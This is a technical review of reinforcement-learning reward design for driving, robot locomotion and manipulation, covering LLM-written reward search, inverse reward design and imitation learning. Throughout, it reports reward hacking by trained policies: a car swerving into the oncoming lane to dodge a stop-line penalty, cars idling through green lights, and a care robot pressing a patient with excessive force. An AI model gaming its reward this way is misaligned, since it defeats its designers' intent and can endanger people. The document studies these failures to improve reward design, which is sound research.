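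One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These values rank the states sensibly enough, but if the water is nine steps from the food, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that goes to eat walks to the food while hungry (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty (10 × 1 = 10), and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9), earning about 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points. The driving rewards that were higher for a crash than for staying parked contain the same mistake.

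Almost all the experts (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it. Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the shaping separate from the reward that defines the task, so that designers can tune the shaping to their algorithm like any other setting.

### Handing the loop to a language model

Trial and error is slow, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to do it. The best-known system is Eureka, by Ma and colleagues. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows one round from a real run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button.

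1. The language model read a description of the task and information about the simulator, but not the reward that comes with it. It wrote eight reward functions as Python code.
2. The system checked that the code worked and trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
3. It measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
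4. It kept the best reward and told the language model how each term in it, such as the one for reaching the button, had changed during training.
5. The language model used this feedback to revise the reward for the next round.

The third step needs a reliable measure of success. A simulator can easily detect whether a robot has pressed a button, but a good merge is much harder to define, which is why the reward was hard to design. A success rate also doesn't measure how the machine succeeded.

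*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, June 2026) addressed both problems by replacing the success rate with a visual judge. The system, RDA, divides a written instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, a model that can interpret images scores the policy's performance on each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

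In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led it to throw the package. An early RDA reward led it to lean on the package with its torso, and the judge gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the package. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing without both hands earned no reward. The humanoid soon delivered the package every time, but its score for following the instruction was still 0.30. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68.

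Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the hand-written rewards. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's but well above the 0.08 for the hand-written rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka performed similarly. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction scores, and GPT-5 was the judge inside RDA. Both are OpenAI models, so they may miss the same faults. RDA also failed to resolve conflicts between subtasks. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring throws.

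### What automated search improves

Researchers have proposed many refinements of this loop, usually testing them on different tasks with different language models. The October study introduced a common test bed, BIRD, and used it to compare six methods, including Eureka and RDA, on simulated control tasks. All but one of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the same language model wrote every reward. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest.

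The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

Most of the others made no clear difference, including several that the researchers had devised themselves.

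The search also didn't bring the rewards closer to the hand-written ones that come with the tasks. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured this distance for four methods over five rounds. It fell significantly in 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. A reward can be good for training without being a good definition of the task, so greater distance isn't necessarily a fault, but a higher score is no evidence that the search has found a better definition.

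Two of the researchers, the only human raters, also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether each policy did the task and whether it moved naturally. Of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the humanoids flailed wildly. The researchers then scripted two movements, hopping backward and rocking in place, and these earned about as much, so the fault lay in the benchmark's hand-written reward and not just in the search.

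In a more worrying case, a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward. At one point it pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A visual judge could easily miss this, because force is hard to see in a video. The two human raters' judgments of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on care tasks. The visual judge did worst on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving visual judges measurements such as speed along with the pictures.

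Two raters from the research team are too few to settle what counts as natural, and their naturalness ratings agreed only moderately overall. For the humanoids, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and a larger panel would probably agree with them.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods above optimize whatever reward the designer or the language model last wrote. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan give the example of a designer who thought only of clear weather and never specified that a car should slow down on wet roads.

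The method assumes that designers write rewards that work reasonably well in the environments they are thinking about:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w},M})\right)$$

$\tilde{w}$ is the written reward, $w^*$ is the true one, and $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. $\xi_{\tilde{w},M}$ is what the machine does in $M$ when it maximizes the written reward, and $R_{w^*}$ scores that behavior by the true reward. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

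Suppose one possible true reward ignores wet roads and another penalizes speed on them. In dry weather they score every drive identically, so the written reward is equally likely under both. It therefore provides no evidence about which one is true, and a cautious planner will slow down on wet roads in case it is the second.

Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. A designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method multiplies the probabilities to find true rewards that would explain them all. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for every environment. In new environments, the gap between the machine's behavior and the best possible behavior was 70% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. But participants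 in the grid world study had to reproduce a path that the researchers showed them, so it tested how well people tune a reward, not how well they decide what they want.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, went further and had the computer choose the next environment for the designer to examine. It picks the environment $M$ that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most:

$$f(M) = H[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}\left[H[w \mid D, \tilde{w}_M]\right]$$

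$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the true reward $w$. $D$ is everything the designer has written so far, and $\tilde{w}_M$ is the reward the designer would write after seeing $M$. The most useful environments are those where the rewards that are still plausible lead to different behavior.

He and Dragan tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. Some of the most useful situations were uncrowded. For example, a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a reward that made the car crash. They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to write rewards for the car. The rewards written with the chosen environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those written with random or difficult-looking environments. Some of the situations the experts rated worst involved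 near misses that broke none of the researchers' rules.

Both methods require computing the best behavior under many possible rewards. That was feasible with a simple car and a fast planner, but He and Dragan say that training a new policy by reinforcement learning for each reward is intractable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behavior where the designer tested it. The average-speed reward that led a car to block the ramp doesn't meet that condition.

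### Checking a reward against human rankings

People can often say which of two drives is better without being able to write a formula for it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a test called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks recorded behaviors, the reward ranks them by return, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau adjusted for ties:

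$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. A driving example shows how it works:

| Behavior | Return | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
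| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. They disagree only on how much risk of a crash is acceptable, which is probably the most important question in the table. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a designer should look at which pairs are wrong as well as the score.

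The test is quick because it needs no new training once the recordings exist. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score in tasks without a fixed end, as long as the behaviors in each pair begin from the same distribution of starting states. But the recordings must be varied, or the test will miss errors in situations they don't cover.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the coefficient they were right 93% of the time, and with a chart of the two rankings as well, 95%. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it was more accurate than most human rankings would be.

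Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of recorded landings and which landing an expert preferred, but only six people also saw the coefficient. Those six people's rewards trained policies that touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Results varied widely between individuals. In the group of five, a mean of 0.20 with the reported standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked. The coefficient didn't save much labor, since people who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

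Rankings can also correct a reward automatically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and train a neural network to add a correction to it. They ask people to compare the resulting policy with a reference policy, such as one already in use. The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it ranks a pair correctly, and mainly to lower the reward for the worse behavior where it doesn't. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

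Muslimani and colleagues instead learn weights directly from rankings, using a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximize. They tested the method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Rankings that favored timid driving produced a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.5 in the default reward, and no reward for overtaking. Cars trained with these weights collided less and finished further back. Rankings that favored aggressive driving produced a collision penalty close to zero, and the cars collided more without finishing significantly higher.

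## How far does a simple reward go without demonstrations?

Each term in a reward has a weight that the designer can get wrong, so one remedy is to use fewer terms. In 2025, Jaeger and colleagues built CaRL, a driving system that earns reward only for progress along its route. It learns by trial and error in simulation, without expert demonstrations.

### Paying only for progress

At each time step, CaRL receives

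$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car covered during the step. Each $p$ is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car breaks a minor rule. Serious infractions end the drive, and $T$ subtracts one more point for the worst of them.

| What the car does | Effect in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Hits something or runs a red light | Drive ends, $T = 1$ |
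| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays more than 30 m from the route or stands still for over 90 seconds | Drive ends, $T = 0$ |
| Drives on the sidewalk or in oncoming lanes | Factor of 0 |
| Drifts from the lane center | Factor falls from 1 at the center to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeds | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| Is on course to hit something within a second | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
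| Accelerates, brakes or turns harshly | Factor between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps |

On the two-kilometer trip from the ramp to the exit, 20 meters of clean driving would earn 1 point. If the car were 4 km/h over the limit and about to hit the vehicle ahead, the same 20 meters would earn 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 points.

The total reward is finite because a route has only 100 percentage points of progress and the factors can only reduce them. A car earns nothing while it waits.

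Roach, a 2021 system, became the most popular reinforcement learning planner for the CARLA driving simulator. It rewards the car at every step for matching a speed, position and heading that hand-written rules calculate. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars therefore learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red one, with no risk of a crash. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but Jaeger and colleagues found that the trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light.

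CaRL's reward also includes driving advice of the kind that Knox and colleagues criticized, in its lane-center factor. Jaeger and colleagues kept this factor because without it the car learned to drive but didn't follow lanes. They wrote eleven rules, counting the infractions that end a drive. The reward is simple mainly because only one of those rules, the one for moving forward, can earn the car any reward.

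### The reward still tolerates crashes

CaRL's reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards, because it scores a crash above staying parked. A car that drives cleanly until it crashes halfway along its route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0.

Because $T$ is small, the reward can also favor a maneuver that will probably end in a crash. Suppose that a car halfway along its route can either stop for good or try a risky gap, after which it would finish cleanly. Trying the gap gains 50 points with probability $p$ and loses 1 point otherwise, so it has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold rises to about 18% with CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, its average speed and a 1 km training route.

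Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that a policy early in training isn't penalized for starting to drive. They argue that the reward has the same optimum as CARLA's driving score, since a complete drive without infractions is best under both. That is true, but it doesn't settle how the reward should rank the imperfect drives that every real driver produces.

In practice a car usually loses little by waiting for a better gap, whereas a crash ends all further progress. CaRL hit other vehicles at about 15% of Roach's rate in the same tests.

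### Why simplicity helped at scale

Earlier researchers had turned to detailed rewards because their algorithms learned poorly from simple ones. Jaeger and colleagues saw the same thing at first, then changed the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that PPO averages over for each update. They trained five policies for each combination and measured the average driving score:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
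|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on Roach's reward learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car still earns Roach's reward for position and heading and loses only the reward for speed, whereas it earns nothing under CaRL's reward. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that small batches make the updates noisy enough for a policy to escape this behavior.

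Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. CaRL scored 31 when trained on 10 million samples with a mini-batch of 1,024. Its score rose to 64 with 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384, a run that took a week on eight GPUs.

CaRL's score of 64 was far above those of the other reinforcement learning systems in the comparison, which scored 22 and 7. It was only 2 points above that of PlanT, a policy trained by imitation on about 470,000 recorded samples. CaRL learned without demonstrations, but it needed hundreds of times more data than PlanT. PlanT imitated PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that scored 73 partly because it reads from the simulator which staged hazard is coming. Nobody could record such demonstrations on a real road, where that information isn't available.

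Its most common failures were being hit from behind by cars running red lights and taking wrong turns, especially missing highway exits.

### The benchmark is a written reward too

On nuPlan, where CaRL trained on 500 million samples, it had the best scores of any purely learned planner that Jaeger and colleagues tested:

| Driver | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
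| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| The human's recorded path | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| CaRL with a reward tuned to nuPlan | 93.9 | 93.1 |

People wrote the nuPlan score and chose its weights, just as they do for a reward. A learner whose reward resembles the score is therefore trained on criteria similar to those used to evaluate it. CaRL's reward for nuPlan penalizes short times to collision, speeding and discomfort, and it uses the benchmark's thresholds for comfort. An imitation learner gets information about these criteria only from the recorded driving.

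Human drivers lose points on nuPlan for slightly exceeding the speed limit, so a perfect imitator would too. CaRL's 1.7-point lead over Diffusion Planner in replayed traffic is therefore weak evidence that it drives better in ways a passenger would notice.

The 7.9-point gap in IDM traffic is more informative, because CaRL had fewer at-fault collisions and completed more of its routes. But half of CaRL's training was in IDM traffic, and Diffusion Planner was not trained in it at all. The human's low score there has a similar cause, since a replayed path doesn't adjust when the surrounding cars behave differently from the recorded ones.

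For the last row of the table, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the soft penalties for speeding, comfort and time to collision with terms added together in the same proportions as in nuPlan. They also doubled the training data, so the gain of about 2.5 points doesn't come from the reward alone. In early experiments, the same kind of reward made CaRL worse in CARLA, where training again got stuck with cars that didn't drive. They recommend this kind of reward only for maximizing nuPlan scores.

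Even the untuned reward needed a change for nuPlan. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished early lost no reward if it then crashed, and the policies drove aggressively. Adding a bonus for each step without a serious infraction fixed this. The bonuses total up to 60 of the 100 available points.

### GIGAFLOW: many rewards at once

CaRL has few trade-offs to tune, while GIGAFLOW trains one policy on a very wide range of them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, in which one neural network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. The policy learns to drive among copies of itself, which is called self-play.

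The reward has ten terms. A road user earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches, plus small amounts for moving along its lane. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, discomfort, reversing and similar faults. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of the weights at random. The collision penalty, for instance, is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|), \qquad \alpha \sim U(0,3)$$

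where $v$ is speed in meters per second. A driver with $\alpha$ near 0 is reckless and one with $\alpha$ near 3 is careful. The policy receives its own weights as an input but can't see anyone else's. It therefore learns many driving styles and also learns to cope with strangers whose style it doesn't know. Some of them drive against traffic, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

This lets a designer who dislikes the result try different reward weights on the same policy without retraining it, though someone still has to choose the final weights.

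One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. At the reported cost of less than \$5 per million km, the run cost under \$8,000. Training used no recordings of human driving, and the maps were distorted versions of eight artificial maps from CARLA.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with IDM traffic, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method. It also beat the rule-based drivers on three sets of CARLA routes and the earlier methods on Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded Waymo scenes. (Its CARLA scores aren't comparable with CaRL's, because CaRL's version of the routes has traffic that moves two to three times faster.)

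These results partly address the concern that a policy scores well only because its training resembles the test. The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all, so a policy that does well on all three benchmarks can't have been fitted to the quirks of one. However, all three reward progress and penalize collisions and leaving the road, as GIGAFLOW's reward does.

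In the Waymax test, one of the policy's goals was the point where the recording of the human driver ended. Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reveal which lane the human chose. So the claim that GIGAFLOW used no human data is true of its training but not entirely true of this test.

In a separate test, the policy drove among copies of itself, with every car set to drive safely, and averaged 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the figures aren't directly comparable because those drivers share the road with other people, who don't all drive carefully.

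The policy drove a long way between incidents even though its crash penalty was lenient, like those Knox and colleagues criticized. At the safest setting, hitting something at 15 meters per second subtracts 4.5 points, about as much as missing four or five waypoints. But with enough practice, the policy could avoid crashes without giving up much else, so it rarely traded safety for progress.

Some of the training world's design also compensated for flaws in the reward. Discounting gives less weight to later rewards, so a car could earn more by running a long red light than by waiting. The designers therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, but the trained cars also waited at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

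### What broke in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They wanted a policy for real streets, so they trained on a detailed map of the city, with 436 km of lanes. They published their results in August 2026 and compared two neural network designs with GIGAFLOW:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | The two Tartu policies |
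|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 30 and 29 |
| LAV routes in CARLA | 99 | 27 and 17 |
| Longest6 routes in CARLA | 92 | 18 and 23 |
| Waymax (GIGAFLOW team's own score) | 99.2 | 93.6 and 96.4 |

The better Waymax policy, a Transformer, rarely collided in CARLA, with collision rates broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's. Its low scores there came mostly from taking wrong turns, getting blocked and breaking traffic rules.

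Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the car's red-light violations. About 84% occurred because their simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. Their simulator penalized a car for touching the stop line on red, but CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line in their simulator spanned only the lane entering the intersection, so the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line.

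The policy also ignored stop signs. The team had deliberately left out a penalty for this because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

To test whether the policy had learned to give way, the researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning the right-of-way rule.

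Relying on other drivers to cooperate works among copies of the same policy but is risky among people. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to pass while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation.

Their study can't show that GIGAFLOW's results were fragile, because the two setups differed too much. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. Map variety may also matter. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports pure self-play runs whose score in IDM traffic rose from 0.30 with 10 training maps to 0.89 with 50,000. (The same study adds half an hour of human driving to make the behavior more human-like.) GIGAFLOW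 ran few red lights under a penalty that Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar to theirs, so more practice on more varied roads might have prevented some of the reward hacking.

More practice is less likely to teach a convention that isn't in the reward, because self-play doesn't favor the human rule over any other rule that prevents crashes. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) found that self-play with rewards for goals and safety often produced unnatural acceleration and overly sharp maneuvers. Over eight seconds, even the closest of the self-play model's simulated drives was on average 12.7 meters from the human's path, compared with 1.5 meters for a strong imitation model.

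### From object positions to cameras and streets

CaRL, GIGAFLOW and the Tartu policies receive the positions of nearby vehicles directly. A real car must estimate them from its sensors, and trial and error becomes much harder when the policy must learn to interpret sensor data as well as drive. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a camera-based policy that learned from reward needed roughly 3,000 times as many steps to pass a driving score of 60 as one that learned from a teacher's actions.

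Recent systems therefore use the reward to train driving and handle vision separately. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a policy by self-play on nuPlan's maps, without any of the recorded traffic, and then connects it to a pretrained vision network. *SHRED* (2026) extends self-play by giving each type of road user its own way of moving, its own reward and its own goals, whereas pedestrians and cyclists in GIGAFLOW move according to the same equations as cars.

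*DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that was trained by self-play and now runs on a small fleet of real cars. Driving logs supply the starting scenes and destinations for its training, but the planner doesn't copy the human drivers. On the road, separate modules detect objects and build the map. A demonstration on a crowded urban road shows that the planner can drive on real streets, but it doesn't measure how often the cars make mistakes.

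### Why written rewards suit walking and drone racing

Hand-written rewards are the standard approach for legged robots. A simulator can model a rigid body, its motors and the contact between its feet and the ground well enough for a policy to work on the real machine, especially if friction and weight vary during training. Success is also easy to measure, because the simulator can compare the robot's speed with a target, such as 1 meter per second, at every time step. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait minutes for feedback. Walking robots also don't usually have to negotiate with people or other machines.

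Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used these advantages in *Learning to walk in minutes using massively parallel deep reinforcement learning* (2021). They simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once, and the robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The reward combines these terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed, forward and sideways | The task itself |
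| Match the commanded turning rate | The task itself |
| Penalty for vertical movement of the body | Prevents bouncing |
| Penalty for rolling and pitching | Keeps the body steady |
| Penalty for joint torque | Saves energy and spares the motors |
| Penalty for fast or jerky joint movement | Reduces wear |
| Penalty for abrupt changes in the commands | Keeps to what real motors can follow |
| Penalty for collisions of the legs with the ground or each other | Prevents damage |
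| Reward for the time each foot spends in the air | Encourages longer steps |

The speed term is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in meters per second. A perfect match gives 1, an error of 0.5 gives 0.37, and an error of 1 gives 0.02. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 meter per second therefore earns almost nothing from this term. But it avoids nearly all the penalties, so if the designer makes them too large, standing still becomes the best policy, as it nearly did for Roach's cars.

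The penalties for torque and leg collisions measure things an owner would care about. The last term is there for shaping. When a foot lands, the robot gets the time the foot was in the air minus half a second, so it is rewarded for long strides and penalized for quick, shuffling ones. Nobody needs long strides for their own sake, but without a term like this, a robot can meet its speed target with tiny, ugly steps.

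With a more complicated body, a controller can earn reward through more kinds of unwanted movement that the reward doesn't account for, such as the flailing of the humanoids in the October 2026 study. Speed is easy to measure, but there is no equally simple measure of a natural gait.

Drone racing suits a written reward even better, because the sport already defines success as passing the gates in the shortest time. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded a drone at each step for how much closer it got to the next gate. They also penalized crashes and added smaller terms that encouraged the drone to keep the gate in view and fly smoothly. Moving away from the gate cancels the reward for approaching it, so the drone can't accumulate reward by circling, as the simulated bicycle did. The researchers used data from real flights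 to correct errors in the simulator. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

### Why manipulation is harder

Both advantages are weaker when a robot handles objects. Small errors in simulated friction or softness determine whether a grip holds, and cloth, food and cables are hard to simulate at all. Outside a simulator, the robot may not know exactly where the object is, especially when its hand blocks the camera.

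Manipulation is also harder to score than walking. A robot that folds a shirt succeeds only at the end of a long sequence of actions, so designers add rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting, and the robot can exploit each of them. Handling a mug, opening a drawer and closing a zipper each require a different reward, whereas one walking reward covers every speed and direction. Force matters as well as position, as with the simulated care robot that pressed too hard on its patient.

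Hand-written rewards can work here when the designer finds terms that carry over between tasks. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning for vision-based dexterous manipulation on humanoids*, Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) based their rewards on which contacts the hands should make and where the object should go. They also tuned the simulator automatically to match the real robot. With this approach, a humanoid learned to grasp objects, lift a box with both hands and pass an object from one hand to the other.

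## Why do small copying errors grow?

Where a task is easier to show than to score, as shirt folding is, an engineer can record an expert and use behavior cloning. The recording supplies $N$ states $s_i$, each with the expert's action $a_i$, and training looks for the policy whose predictions come closest to those actions:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\left(\pi, s_i, a_i\right)$$

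The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. For a choice among a few actions, it can be 0 when the prediction matches the expert's action and 1 when it doesn't. Another option is the log loss, $-\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. For a steering angle, designers often use the squared difference between the predicted angle and the expert's.

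The formula averages over states the expert visited, which may differ from those the policy reaches when it drives. Because of this difference, called distribution shift, a low loss on the recordings is weak evidence that the policy can drive.

### How one mistake can spoil a whole drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of distribution shift can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a drive lasts $T$ steps and that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let $e$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's drives. For simplicity, assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The argument then takes four steps:

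1. Let the expert drive while the policy only predicts. The expected number of disagreements per drive is $Te$, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most $Te$.
2. On a drive with no disagreement, the policy would have driven exactly as the expert did, at no extra cost.
3. On any other drive, the policy would have left the expert's path at the first disagreement. The recordings may contain nothing about what to do from there, so in the worst case every remaining step is bad. That adds at most $T$ to the cost.
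4. A probability of at most $Te$ times an extra cost of at most $T$ gives $T^2e$.

If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows 100 bad steps, which is all of them. If mistakes didn't compound, the policy would average one. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake:

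| After a mistake | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 1 |
| The next mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| The policy never recovers, and mistakes are equally likely at every step | 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and it always errs on the first step | 100 |

The last row reaches the bound exactly. A policy that errs on the first step of every drive but would match the expert on the other 99 has an average error rate of 1 in 100. The figure of 29 comes from a formula that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) takes from earlier work on predicting sequences, where each prediction depends on the one before.

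The effect of the square is clearest when mistakes are rare. If $e$ is 0.001, mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, and the policy never recovers from one, it has about 5 bad steps in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive.

Real drives are much longer than this. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned the simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of recordings. The policy sets the throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second, so one minute of driving takes 1,200 decisions. Over that minute, the bound guarantees nothing unless the policy disagrees with the expert less than once in 1,200 steps. Kieto nevertheless reports that the car drove for hours without a collision, including on routes not in the recordings.

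That observation did not come from a controlled test, and the conditions were easy. The car was alone on the road, and the simulator supplied the center line of the lane ahead. Each recording also began with the car slightly off-center or at a slight angle, so the data included small corrections. A car that drifts a little in an empty lane can usually steer back, whereas in the worst case it never does.

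### Having the expert label the learner's states

Cloned policies lack examples of how to recover, so Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting some. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
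4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

If a cloned car drifts onto the shoulder of the ramp, the expert labels those states with the steering that would bring it back. The next policy learns from these examples. It may make a different mistake, and the expert labels the resulting states in the next round.

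In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the driving decisions. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

The proof relies on retraining on all the data, which makes each new policy the best fit to every state collected so far. For suitable losses, online learning theory then guarantees that the average error of these policies, with each measured on the states it reached itself, approaches that of the best single policy for all the data. At least one of them must therefore do about that well on its own states. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

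A low error on the policy's own states gives a better bound. Suppose that the policy drives the first part of a route and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action. If that action matches the expert's, the cost stays the same. If it doesn't, the cost rises by at most $u$, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert drives from then on. It takes $T$ such changes to get from a drive that is all expert to one that is all policy, so

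$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe$$

where $e$ is now the error rate on states that the policy itself reaches. The bound grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays small, which means that the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. If a wobble in the lane costs at most three bad steps, the policy in the earlier example has at most 3 × 100 × 0.01, or 3, extra bad steps. If one wrong action puts the car on a bridge with no exit, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2e$ again.

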